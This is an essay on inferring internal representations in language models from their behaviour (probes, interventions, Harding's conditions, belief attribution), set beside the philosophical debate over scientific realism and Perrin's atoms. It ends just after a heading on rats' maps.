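# Inferring internal representations in language models from their behaviour

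## What is being inferred, and from what

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting it, and people often explain their successes by what is inside them. For example, people say that a model that answers geography questions well must have some inner map, and that a model that writes grammatical sentences must have learned the grammar. These explanations infer an internal representation from text, which anyone can check. An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Philosophers of science have long argued over similar inferences from the observed to the unobserved, with atoms as the standard case. Researchers can check at least some of the inferences about language models by examining the network's internals.

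### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. To produce a long answer, a program repeatedly runs the model, draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text.

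The model uses only arithmetic to get from the text to the probabilities. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). In "The cat sat on the", the list for "sat" might come to encode that "cat" is the subject. The model computes the probabilities from the final list for the last token.

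Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They differ for every input and last only as long as the computation. The weights are the numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next and determine how each layer transforms the activations it receives. Training sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments that raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next in a huge body of text. The "405B" in Llama 3.1 405B refers to its 405 billion weights.

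### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural evidence is whatever one can learn from a model's outputs without looking at its inner states. Output probabilities count as behaviour, even though ordinary users never see them, because they are the network's direct output and the printed words are sampled from them. The reasoning steps that many models write before an answer also count, because they consist of tokens produced like any others. These steps may or may not describe the computation faithfully, and reading them is not the same as reading activations. Internal evidence comes from reading or changing the activations or the weights.

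Behaviour can leave open how a system produced it. In a toy example from Mueller's (2026) lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a program labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. The program might have some grasp of the reviewer's opinion, but a short list of keywords gives the same two answers: "great", "good" and "love" mean positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" mean negative, and anything else is positive. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that language models and people may also produce similar outputs by different internal computations.

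Better behavioural tests, such as the input "not great", would expose the keyword list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating the study of behaviour and the study of mechanisms as rivals. Different algorithms fail in different ways, so carefully recording a model's errors can provide evidence for or against a hypothesis about its internal workings. Researchers who alter a network's activations also usually judge the result by how its output changes.

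Most of the evidence is behavioural. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence for a range of presumed capabilities and finds that this is true of every one. Internal evidence requires access to the weights, which has mostly confined such research to small models and narrow tasks, except where the developers of the largest models do it themselves.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a given property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from a model's activations. For this property, they run the model on many sentences, record the activations for each, label them "singular" or "plural", and train the probe on some of these examples. If it then labels the remaining examples correctly, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

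A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Activations retain a good deal about the input words, and a probe can learn for itself which words are plural. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), a probe for grammatical number scored close to 100% on the decoders of Whisper, a speech recognition model. It also scored very high on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the probe had probably just learned to recognise the words. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that most earlier probing work on number left open whether the models used the encodings it found.

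A probe's failure is no easier to interpret than its success. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose competently between two actions, but a probe for information bearing on the choice scored only 0.020. A baseline that used only features of the text and the model's observed choice, without access to activations, scored 0.195. The probe's design made it insensitive to the identities of the labels, so its failure could not show that the model did not represent the information.

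To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model given "I ate these" should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If a researcher edits what looks like the encoding of grammatical number in the activations for "these" from plural to singular, and "apple" becomes more probable than "apples", the model was relying on that encoding.

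### Harding's conditions for representation

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", which makes it trivial that models have them. The philosophical notion is narrower, and Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* makes it testable. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions.

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
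- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers disagree about the details, and not as a strict definition.

A successful probe establishes Information. The information that the activations h carry about the property Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss, its average penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, is at least H(Z|h). If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about grammatical number.

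Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention that removes that information and changes nothing else. Harding requires that the intervention make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while probes for other properties keep making roughly the same predictions. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If erasing information about grammatical number moves both towards 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99%, the intervention has disturbed something else, probably tense.

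To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher looks at the model's mistakes, pushes the activations towards the true value, and checks whether the output improves. This condition matters because researchers talk about representations largely to explain errors. It also distinguishes a model that has the subject's grammatical number wrong from one that has no information about number.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They tested whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when other words, often including nouns of the opposite number, came between the subject and the verb. It did so for 78.1% of the original test sentences.

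The hidden state of the network's upper layer contained information about the verb's number. Probes on that state identified the number with 90% accuracy, averaged over word positions, in sentences that the network got right, and with 62% accuracy in sentences that it got wrong.

Behaviour alone would have left those errors ambiguous. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that language models still struggle with agreement in complicated sentences, and that they may therefore be following narrower patterns instead of a general rule. Giulianelli and colleagues could examine the network's internal states. In the failed sentences, number was already encoded less well at the subject, and probe accuracy fell below chance after an intervening noun of the opposite number. They conclude that the information is gone by then. But if it were gone, the probes should score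 at chance. A score below chance suggests that the network was encoding the wrong number, which is misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

They then changed the activations just after the subject to move the probe's prediction slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and let the network process the rest of the sentence. Before the change, the network scored the incorrect "suggest" slightly above "suggests" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests" (−5.698 against −5.753, where higher means more probable). Afterwards, it scored "suggests" at −5.691 and "suggest" at −6.436. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences.

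This is good evidence for Misrepresentation and fairly good evidence for Use, since the nudge could hardly have changed the verb if the network did not use that part of its state. It falls short of Harding's ideal in one respect, because the experiment showed that the network's general word prediction stayed about the same but did not test, property by property, that only number had changed.

Researchers have since applied the approach to transformers, the design behind current language models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies six transformers with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. It isolates a single axis in the activations tied to verb number and reflects the model's state across it, from the singular side to the plural or back. Estimates of the axis and its causal effect stabilised after only 64 prompts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical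 Number in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether particular features (patterns of activation that researchers treat as units of meaning) help cause plural verbs, using pairs of sentences that differ only in "man" and "men".

### Representing and believing

It is more tempting to say that a network has beliefs when it represents facts than when it represents grammatical number, so three claims about facts should be kept apart. The first is that a model behaves as if, for example, Paris is the capital of France, because it gives the right answer and draws the right conclusions from it. The second is that the model has an inner state that represents this proposition. The third is that the model believes it. How these claims are related depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

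On representational accounts, which Goldstein and Levinstein trace to Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes p only if some state inside it represents p and shapes what the system infers and does, as a belief would. A system can therefore represent p without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by the standard they have to meet, since a belief is defective if it is not true. A model in the middle of a fairy tale may well represent the wolf as able to talk, and that state is not defective merely because real wolves cannot. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), ask that a candidate belief state be accurate and coherent, that it take the same form across different subjects, and that the model use it.

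Other accounts treat belief as a pattern of behaviour. Interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, and that its internal make-up is not directly relevant. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) ranks the main theories by how much internal structure they require, with interpretationism near the bottom and representationalism at the top.

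Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, groups interpretationism with behaviourism as forms of superficialism, the view that readily observed facts wholly determine what someone believes. In his example, a block of balsa wood that always acted and reacted outwardly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous would, on these views, believe that they are hideous. Such a block is presumably impossible to build, but the example shows that superficialism allows something to have a belief about dungarees even if nothing inside it could represent them.

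Schwitzgebel's own version is less purely behavioural. He compares beliefs to personality traits: an extravert is simply someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever the brain states responsible. Since he includes dispositions to conscious experience, behaviour cannot settle on his view whether a language model fully believes anything. For practical purposes he proposes a thinner notion, "belief*", that leaves consciousness out. A model believes* p if it

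- consistently affirms p when someone asks,
- often brings p in where it is relevant,
- rarely denies p or writes as though ignorant of it,
- commonly draws the plain consequences of p, and
- stays fairly steady in all this unless new evidence turns up.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) had already tested models against a similar criterion of his, scoring their answers for accuracy and logical coherence.

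By this standard, Schwitzgebel found that the models of early 2025 fell short on many subjects, though they met it on the capital of France. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron's atomic number as 27, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Later models do better, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well.

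If belief is a pattern of behaviour, then behaviour can settle whether a model believes p. Testers still have to make an inference, because the pattern covers every question that someone might ask the model and they can ask only some of them. But they only have to infer further behaviour from the behaviour they observe, and whether the model also has an inner state that represents p remains open. If belief requires such a state, testers have to infer the state from behaviour before they can conclude that the model believes p.

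Can good performance justify the claim that a model represents a particular thing, when other mechanisms might produce the same answers? And can poor performance refute such a claim? The LSTM represented number even though it chose the wrong verb in about a fifth of its test sentences.

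## Atoms and other unobservables in science

Physicists once faced a similar question about atoms. In the nineteenth century, atomic theory explained a good deal about gases and chemical reactions, but nobody could see an atom, and some leading physicists and chemists thought the theory was at best useful for calculation. By about 1910, most of them had come to believe in atoms. Philosophers still disagree about whether the evidence justified this belief.

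An unobservable, in this debate, is something that unaided human senses cannot detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observables, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservables. Representations in a brain or a network are arguably unobservable too. Devitt's *Realism/Anti-Realism* defines scientific realism as the claim that most of the essential unobservables of well-established current theories exist independently of anyone's mind. This definition excludes entities that a theory could do without, as well as speculation in new research. A realist in this sense can still think that physicists are wrong about many of the properties of atoms.

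### How Perrin counted molecules

The doubts about atoms were partly scientific. No consistent model of the atom fitted the evidence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*. The light that gases emit seemed to require atoms that vibrate, while measurements of how gases absorb heat seemed to require rigid ones.

The French physicist Jean Perrin supplied the evidence that changed most minds about atoms. He studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, which is visible through a microscope. If molecules in the liquid cause the jiggling by colliding with the grains, how far the grains move depends on Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water.

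Grains heavier than water tend to sink, but the collisions keep scattering them upwards, so they form a cloud that thins out with height, as the atmosphere does. If n(h) is the concentration of grains at height h, the molecular theory implies

n(h) = n(0) · exp(−mghN / RT)

Here m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature, and R is the gas constant, which is known from measurements on gases. Perrin could measure everything in the equation except N, so he could calculate N by counting grains at different heights. In one series, with resin grains about 0.2 micrometres in radius, the concentration roughly halved with every 30 micrometres of height, which gives a value for N of about 7 × 10²³.

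A second method used the distance that grains wander. Albert Einstein had shown in 1905 that a grain's mean squared displacement along a line in time t should be RTt / (3πηaN), where a is the grain's radius and η is the viscosity of the liquid. Physicists also derived N without using grains, from the spectrum of heat radiation, the blue of the sky and the helium that radium gives off. Perrin collected more than a dozen estimates, which fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

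The agreement was impressive because the methods rely on such different physical processes. If several methods like this point to the same unobservable thing, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the thing did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that scientists often build or adjust a new technique to reproduce the results of older ones, which makes agreement weaker evidence. This can hardly explain all of the agreement Perrin found, since Max Planck had derived his estimate from heat radiation years before Perrin counted any grains.

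Realists apply similar reasoning to science as a whole. According to the success argument, or "no miracles" argument, the best scientific theories predict observations so accurately that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Some critics think this reasoning is a statistical mistake. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of people have the disease, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill. Similarly, a theory's success makes it likely to be true only if true theories are not too rare to begin with, and nobody has an independent way to find out how rare they are. The philosopher John Worrall thinks this criticism does not apply to the success argument, because stating the argument in terms of such probabilities distorts it.

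### The empiricist argument

Empiricists hold that all factual knowledge rests on experience, and many have concluded that nobody can know about unobservables. Boyd (1983) argues against this conclusion in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, but first states the argument for it, which he considers simple and very powerful.

1. Two theories are empirically equivalent if they make the same predictions about everything observable.
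2. For any theory about unobservables, one can construct any number of empirically equivalent theories that give contradictory accounts of the unobservables.
3. Evidence for or against a theory consists in the success or failure of its observable predictions.
4. Any possible evidence therefore supports all these theories equally.
5. So no evidence can show which of them is right about the unobservables.

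One rival to the atomic theory is that matter is continuous, but grains, gases and everything else observable behave exactly as they would if matter consisted of atoms. Perrin's results fit this rival just as well. Physicists may find the atomic theory simpler or easier to use, but an empiricist regards these as practical advantages that have no bearing on its truth. The evidence shows at most that both theories reliably predict what people will observe.

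Boyd focuses on the principle that evidence cannot distinguish between empirically equivalent theories. The principle is attractive because it looks like a precise way of saying that factual knowledge rests on experience. He accepts that idea but thinks the principle misstates it.

### Constructive empiricism

The logical positivists, the leading empiricists of the early twentieth century, did not take talk of electrons literally and tried to explain its meaning through its connections with observation. Bas van Fraassen gave this up in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, which introduced constructive empiricism, the most influential modern form of empiricism about science. On this view, "there are atoms" means what it appears to mean and is either true or false, but science does not aim to find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that,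 on this view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that all their claims about observable things and events are true. Scientists who accept a theory commit themselves to working with it, but they need only believe that it is empirically adequate. They can therefore explain things by appeal to molecules, and plan experiments on them, without believing that molecules exist.

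Empirical adequacy is still a demanding standard, because it covers every observable event, past, present and future, whether or not anyone observes it. Jupiter's moons count as observable because a person could travel close enough to see them. Someone who looks at a cell through a microscope counts as observing an image, not the cell. Even Perrin's grains count as unobservable, since they are too small to see with the naked eye.

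Constructive empiricism is a view about the aim of science, and people who hold it can still believe in atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises its defenders not to rest it on the argument from equivalent theories. Van Fraassen thinks people can rationally believe more than their evidence supports as long as they remain consistent and coherent, so he has no reason to call belief in atoms irrational. Gideon Rosen compared the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena with the hypothesis that it fits all those observed so far. Present evidence does not favour either, so by the same argument it would also be irrational to believe that a theory is empirically adequate.

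Van Fraassen appeals to caution instead. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, and believing that it is true goes further. He denies that someone who takes the smaller risk might as well take the larger one.

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) also explains why the agreement among Perrin's numbers mattered, as an alternative to the usual story that Perrin proved atoms real. On this account, scientists require that measurement can, under some conditions, determine the value of every significant quantity in a theory, and that different methods give the same value. The atomic theory had trouble meeting this requirement until Perrin showed how. Perrin's calculations assumed the theory, because the equation for the cloud of grains yields N only if there are molecules. Van Fraassen compares this with how Newton's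 followers relied on Newton's laws to measure masses.

A test that assumes a theory can still be a real test of it if the measurements could have contradicted the theory. Van Fraassen illustrates this with the gas law PV = RT, in which R is an unknown constant. If the pressure is 2, the volume 3 and the temperature 30, R must be 0.2. A second measurement with pressure 3, volume 1 and temperature 15 gives 0.2 again. If the second temperature had been 11, no value of R would have fitted both measurements. Perrin's methods could have disagreed with one another in the same way.

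Van Fraassen also points out that Perrin modelled molecules as perfectly hard and perfectly elastic spheres, although well-established research had already shown that this model could not fit all the phenomena. This is awkward for anyone who thinks Perrin established the truth of a particular theory of atoms, but less so for Devitt, whose realism requires only that atoms exist. The main weakness of van Fraassen's reading is that it explains why physicists valued the agreement but not why the methods agreed. He does not think every agreement needs a scientific explanation, but realists find this one too striking to leave unexplained.

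### Boyd on the usual realist replies

Boyd thinks the usual replies to the empiricist argument give some reason to doubt it, but that none identifies what is wrong with it. Some realists reply that there is no sharp line between the observable and the unobservable. Boyd answers that an empiricist needs only clear cases of unobservables, and atoms are a clear case.

A more ambitious version of this reply extends observation one step at a time. People can confirm the laws of lenses on objects they can see, use those laws to justify trusting a light microscope, and use what they find with the microscope to justify trusting the next instrument. Boyd is not sure this can even begin, because the laws of lenses have to hold for invisible objects too, and an empiricist may say that people have confirmed them only for visible ones. Even if it can, he thinks it will not reach atoms, because the methods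 for detecting atoms rely on theories about them. Perrin's equation for N is an example of such a method.

Other realists point out that scientists never test a theory alone. They combine it with auxiliary hypotheses, which are background assumptions about instruments, materials and other laws. Two theories with the same observable consequences may make different predictions once scientists add these assumptions. Boyd replies that the empiricist can apply the argument to "total sciences", which already include all their background assumptions.

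Boyd suspects that most realists are realists because of the success argument. But someone convinced by it still does not know which step of the empiricist argument is false.

### Abduction about observables

Boyd's own case begins with abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains the evidence, as people do when they believe in atoms because atoms explain Perrin's results. The empiricists Boyd has in mind reject such inferences to unobservables but accept ordinary generalisations about observables, such as that the next balloon will expand when heated. He calls this combination "selective skepticism".

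Chakravartty's Stanford Encyclopedia article on realism uses a similar phrase, "selective optimism/skepticism", for forms of realism that accept only parts of scientific theories. Explanationists believe in whatever a theory needs to succeed, entity realists believe in things that scientists can manipulate, and structural realists believe in the relations between unobservable things but not in accounts of their nature. All three claim some knowledge of the unobservable, so none of them is a selective sceptic in Boyd's sense.

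Boyd argues that selective scepticism is unstable, because scientists rely on theories about unobservables even when they generalise about observables. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many generalisations. If every balloon observed so far has expanded when heated, perhaps all balloons do, or perhaps all except those in green rooms. Scientists take only a few of these possibilities seriously, and their theories largely determine which. The molecular theory gives them a reason to think that the pressure around the balloon matters and the colour of the walls does not. Theories also help them decide what an experiment has to control for and how strongly its result supports a generalisation. If nobody has good reason to believe the theories, it is unclear why anyone should trust the generalisations.

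An empiricist might answer that scientists' good record justifies trusting their methods, whatever the standing of the theories behind them. It is a record of successful predictions, so it concerns only observables. Boyd replies that someone still has to identify the methods that have this record, since infinitely many rules fit the finitely many decisions scientists have made. One plausible rule is that scientists should redesign their measuring procedures to suit the best-confirmed theory. The natural reason to credit past successes to this rule, rather than to another that fits the same decisions, is that the best-confirmed theory is probably right about the quantities scientists want to measure. An empiricist cannot give that reason. Furthermore, treating past successes as evidence of future ones is already an inductive judgement of the kind that the record was supposed to justify.

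A constructive empiricist could reply that scientists can use the molecular theory to choose between generalisations without believing it. The empiricist would then have to explain why we should trust choices guided by a theory that may be false. Boyd's argument does shift some of the burden of proof onto empiricists who allow abduction only to observables, since they have to justify that restriction.

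Realists say that the inference to atoms is of the same kind as everyday abductions, such as inferring that there is a mouse from nibbled cheese and droppings in the kitchen and scratching in the wall. Van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* that people may be following a more modest rule, which is to believe that the best explanation is empirically adequate. Since a mouse is observable, believing that there is a mouse amounts to believing that everything observable is as it would be if there were one. Atoms are unobservable, so someone can believe that everything observable is as it would be if there were atoms without believing that atoms exist. Because the mouse inference fits both rules, it does not settle whether to believe in atoms, and the realist needs an argument like Boyd's to show that the modest rule is not enough.

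### Why scientific methods work

Boyd's second argument is itself an abduction. The methods of mature sciences depend heavily on background theories, yet they keep producing theories that predict well. Boyd thinks the only plausible explanation is that the background theories are approximately true, including in what they imply about unobservables. Such theories help scientists design good experiments and make good guesses. The results improve the theories, which in turn improve the methods. Boyd's argument starts from the reliability of the methods that produce theories, whereas the usual success argument starts from the accurate predictions of particular theories.

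If he is right, step 3 of the empiricist argument is false. A new hypothesis gains support from fitting well with approximately true theories, as well as from its own predictions. Boyd counts this fit as indirect empirical evidence, because the established theories have passed tests of their own. The rival hypothesis that matter only behaves as if it consisted of atoms makes the same predictions as the atomic theory, but it has less support because it conflicts with the rest of physics and chemistry. A rival total science would also have less support, because it would conflict with the one that scientists have developed and tested.

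Boyd applies his argument only to mature sciences with intricate methods, such as modern physics and chemistry. He allows that people may find useful generalisations by chance, without relying on a true theory. He also accepts that scientists must at some point have arrived at theories close enough to the truth for the process to start, and that this was a historical accident which the scientific method cannot explain.

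Arthur Fine objected that the argument is circular, because empiricists doubt that abduction to unobservables is legitimate and Boyd defends realism by such an abduction. Boyd grants a kind of circularity. He argues that it would be fatal for a practice that was suspect from the start, like palm reading, but that abduction looks legitimate until someone accepts the empiricist principle. He thinks it sensible to compare the two accounts of scientific knowledge as wholes. The realist can explain why scientific methods work and still say that knowledge rests on experience, while the empiricist struggles to justify even generalisations about observables. This comparison will not persuade someone who denies that the reliability of science needs an explanation. The charge of selective scepticism is harder to dismiss, because it concerns generalisations that the empiricist also wants to keep.

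### Devitt's strategy

Devitt develops Boyd's point into a general method for defending what he calls "unobservable rights". The realist's opponent in this debate believes in observables such as stones and trees, and so must have some justification for rejecting the suggestion that an evil demon produces all their experiences. The realist asks for that justification and tries to show that it also supports belief in unobservables. The realist then tries to show that the case against unobservables is no better than the case against observables, a case both sides reject.

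Devitt uses this method against the claim that evidence underdetermines theories, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories. He distinguishes a weak version of the claim from a strong one.

- **Weak underdetermination (WU):** any theory has rivals that entail the same observational evidence that people actually have.
- **Strong underdetermination (SU):** any theory about unobservables has rivals that all possible observational evidence supports equally well.

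WU is plainly true. The demon hypothesis can entail every experience anyone has had, so it is a rival of this sort to the belief that there are stones. Nobody can therefore deduce from experience that stones exist, and believing in them requires ampliative inference, whose conclusions go beyond its premises. But this is no more of a problem for atoms than for stones. SU would be a special problem for atoms, because it implies that even ampliative inference doesn't help, however much evidence comes in. An empiricist who believes in stones but not atoms therefore needs SU, and usually argues for it by claiming that every theory about unobservables has empirically equivalent rivals.

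We can construct such a rival to any theory. If T is the atomic theory, its rival T* says that everything observable is exactly as T implies, but that T is false. T* is therefore empirically equivalent to T.

Devitt thinks that dismissing T* as a trick, as many people would, begs the question unless the realist can give a principled reason. His reason is that T* resembles the demon hypothesis, so whatever form of ampliative inference justifies the empiricist in preferring stones to the demon should also justify preferring T to T*. Only rivals that survive this inference are genuine, and the argument for SU needs genuine rivals.

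How many rivals this removes depends, as Devitt says, on how the empiricist proposes to answer the demon hypothesis. Suppose the empiricist trusts only simple generalisation, such as inferring from the stones people have seen to the stones they have not. That inference supports no conclusions about atoms, so it does not favour T over T*. But it does not answer the demon hypothesis, since it assumes that people have seen stones. Abduction would answer the hypothesis, and it also favours T. Gilbert Harman went further and argued that simple generalisation is justified only when it gives the best explanation of the evidence. Devitt's strategy is strongest here, though an empiricist could still defend some rule that covers all observables and nothing else.

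### Three readings of empirical equivalence

Once trick rivals are excluded, the empiricist has to claim that every theory about unobservables has genuine rivals that are empirically equivalent to it. Devitt distinguishes three things this claim might mean.

- **EE1:** the theory and its rivals entail the same possible observations by themselves.
- **EE2:** they entail the same possible observations when one combines them with the background assumptions that scientists accept at a given time.
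- **EE3:** they entail the same possible observations when one combines them with any background assumptions that could ever be acceptable.

EE1 is too weak to support SU, because theories entail few observations by themselves. The claim that matter consists of atoms implies nothing about how resin grains spread out in water. To get a prediction, Perrin also needed the mass of the grains, the density of water and an account of how collisions move the grains. Van Fraassen agrees that no one has ever tested the hypothesis of atomic structure by itself. Two theories that have the same observable consequences by themselves may therefore have different ones when combined with further assumptions.

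EE2 takes this into account but is tied to a particular time. In 1890 some scientists preferred energetics, which treated energy rather than atoms as basic. Suppose that nothing scientists then accepted would have allowed them to test energetics against the atomic theory. Einstein's analysis of Brownian motion and Perrin's techniques for preparing and counting grains later provided new assumptions, and with these the atomic theory yielded precise predictions about things anyone could count. The two theories would support SU only if they remained equivalent whatever scientists went on to discover, which is EE3.

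Devitt sees no reason to believe EE3, because people keep inventing instruments and experiments that bring new background assumptions, with no known limit. He concedes that a particular theory might have a genuine rival that nobody can ever rule out. But scientists will rarely have grounds to think this of a given theory, and they have none to think it of every theory. He also thinks EE2 is probably false, since once the trick rivals are excluded, there is no reason to expect every theory to face a genuine one at all times.

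The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may rely on a looser notion of observation than van Fraassen's. But a new instrument produces new readings and images that people can see, even though it doesn't make atoms visible to the naked eye. Two theories can predict different readings and images, so the reply seems to work even on his strict notion.

A more serious problem is that new instruments don't help against T*, because its defender can predict whatever the atomic theory turns out to predict about them. Only the comparison with the demon rules out T*, and the point about new instruments then deals with the remaining rivals. Devitt could answer Boyd's worry about total sciences in the same way, since a total science that copies all the predictions of the accepted one but denies that its unobservables exist is T* on a larger scale.

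### The best of a bad lot

Much of this depends on abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and van Fraassen has objections to it that do not rely on contrived rival hypotheses. In *A Metaphysics for Scientific Realism*, Chakravartty says that such an inference yields the truth only if people correctly rank the available hypotheses by how likely they are to be true, and the true hypothesis is among them.

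Van Fraassen questions the first condition by treating simplicity, unity and explanatory power as practical virtues. These virtues make a theory more useful to people, but nature may be complicated and untidy. Newton's theory explained many phenomena but is neither true nor empirically adequate.

His best-known objection concerns the second condition. Even people who are good at ranking hypotheses can only rank those that someone has thought of, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". A list containing a claim and its denial is certain to include the truth, but the bare denial that atoms exist explains none of Perrin's results. Someone has to propose another cause for them, and the number of possible proposals is unlimited. Kyle Stanford supports this objection with historical evidence, arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of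 their day supported equally well and that later scientists came to accept.

Realists can require that the best explanation also be good before anyone believes it, which rules out cases where all the candidate explanations are obviously bad. The atomic explanation of Perrin's agreeing estimates would meet any reasonable standard. However, a false explanation can also be good enough to meet the standard.

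The bad lot problem also affects conclusions about observables. A detective's list of suspects, for example, may not include the culprit. Stathis Psillos argued that van Fraassen's objections, if they worked, would therefore undermine van Fraassen's own empiricism too. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) tries to rebut this charge. The charge has some force, because every theory that scientists have thought of may be empirically inadequate as well as false. But because van Fraassen has a permissive view of rationality, he only has to say that people may believe a theory is empirically adequate, not that any rule obliges them to. He must then also let the realist believe in atoms, so the two no longer disagree about whether the evidence permits that belief.

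Van Fraassen also argues that the success of science can be explained without realism. He compares theories to organisms in a struggle for survival. Scientists discard the theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones they keep are successful. Devitt replies that this explains why people hold successful theories, but not why those theories succeed. Selection also does little to explain why a theory later makes correct predictions of a kind that played no part in its selection.

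Finally, van Fraassen points out that explanation has to stop somewhere and scientists do not insist on explaining every correlation. In quantum mechanics, measurements on separated particles can be perfectly correlated, and no proposed explanation has won acceptance. Alan Musgrave answered that realists never required an explanation of everything. They need only say that a good explanation is a reason for belief when there is one, as there is for Perrin's results.

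### The argument from past failures

Another argument against realism is based on the history of science, which contains many successful theories whose unobservables do not exist. Chemists once explained burning with phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned. Larry Laudan published a list of such theories in 1981. If most of the unobservables in past theories do not exist, the argument goes, the same is probably true of those in present theories. Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction, or pessimistic meta-induction.

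Devitt thinks the premise is exaggerated. Phlogiston does not exist, but the atoms that nineteenth-century chemists believed in do, and many other cases are unclear. Showing that most past theories were false would not be enough either, because scientists replace false theories more often than true ones. Suppose scientists in nine fields each keep one true theory throughout, while those in a tenth field go through twenty false ones. Then 20 of the 29 theories are false, but at any moment nine of the ten accepted theories are true. Devitt takes this point from Marc Lange, who calls the mistake the "turnover fallacy". To avoid it, the pessimist has to show that at most times in the past, most of the unobservables scientists believed in were not real.

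Devitt argues that even that would not be enough, because improved instruments and methods have made scientists much better at finding out about unobservables than they were two centuries ago. Their record may therefore have improved too, and the pessimist would have to show that it has not. If it has improved, but not enough to support full realism, Devitt is willing to retreat to the claim that a high proportion of the unobservables in well-established theories exist.

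This is a reasonable answer to the induction, but it has a weak point. People judge whether the record has improved by comparing past theories with present ones, and a confident physicist in 1890 could have made the same comparison and reached the same conclusion. However, that physicist had nothing like Perrin's evidence, in which a dozen independent methods arrived at one number.

Even a few past failures also cause trouble for the success argument. If chemists could predict successfully with a theory of something that does not exist, success does not guarantee truth. Devitt responds by explaining the old theory's success through the unobservables of the new one. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston correctly expected a candle in a closed jar to go out, because they thought the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. The candle actually goes out because burning uses up the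 limited oxygen in the jar. Something unobservable still explains the successful prediction, but it is oxygen rather than the phlogiston that chemists of the time would have cited.

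## Rats' maps, mental images and grammar in psychology

Psychologists have disagreed about inner representations much as physicists once disagreed about atoms. In the first half of the twentieth century, behaviourists tried to explain what animals and people do without speculating about their minds. From the 1950s onwards, many psychologists and linguists returned to inner representations, inferring them from how rats run mazes, how long people take to solve visual puzzles and how people speak. Someone who believes in atoms can still doubt these inferences, for reasons that differ from case to case.

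### Maps in rats

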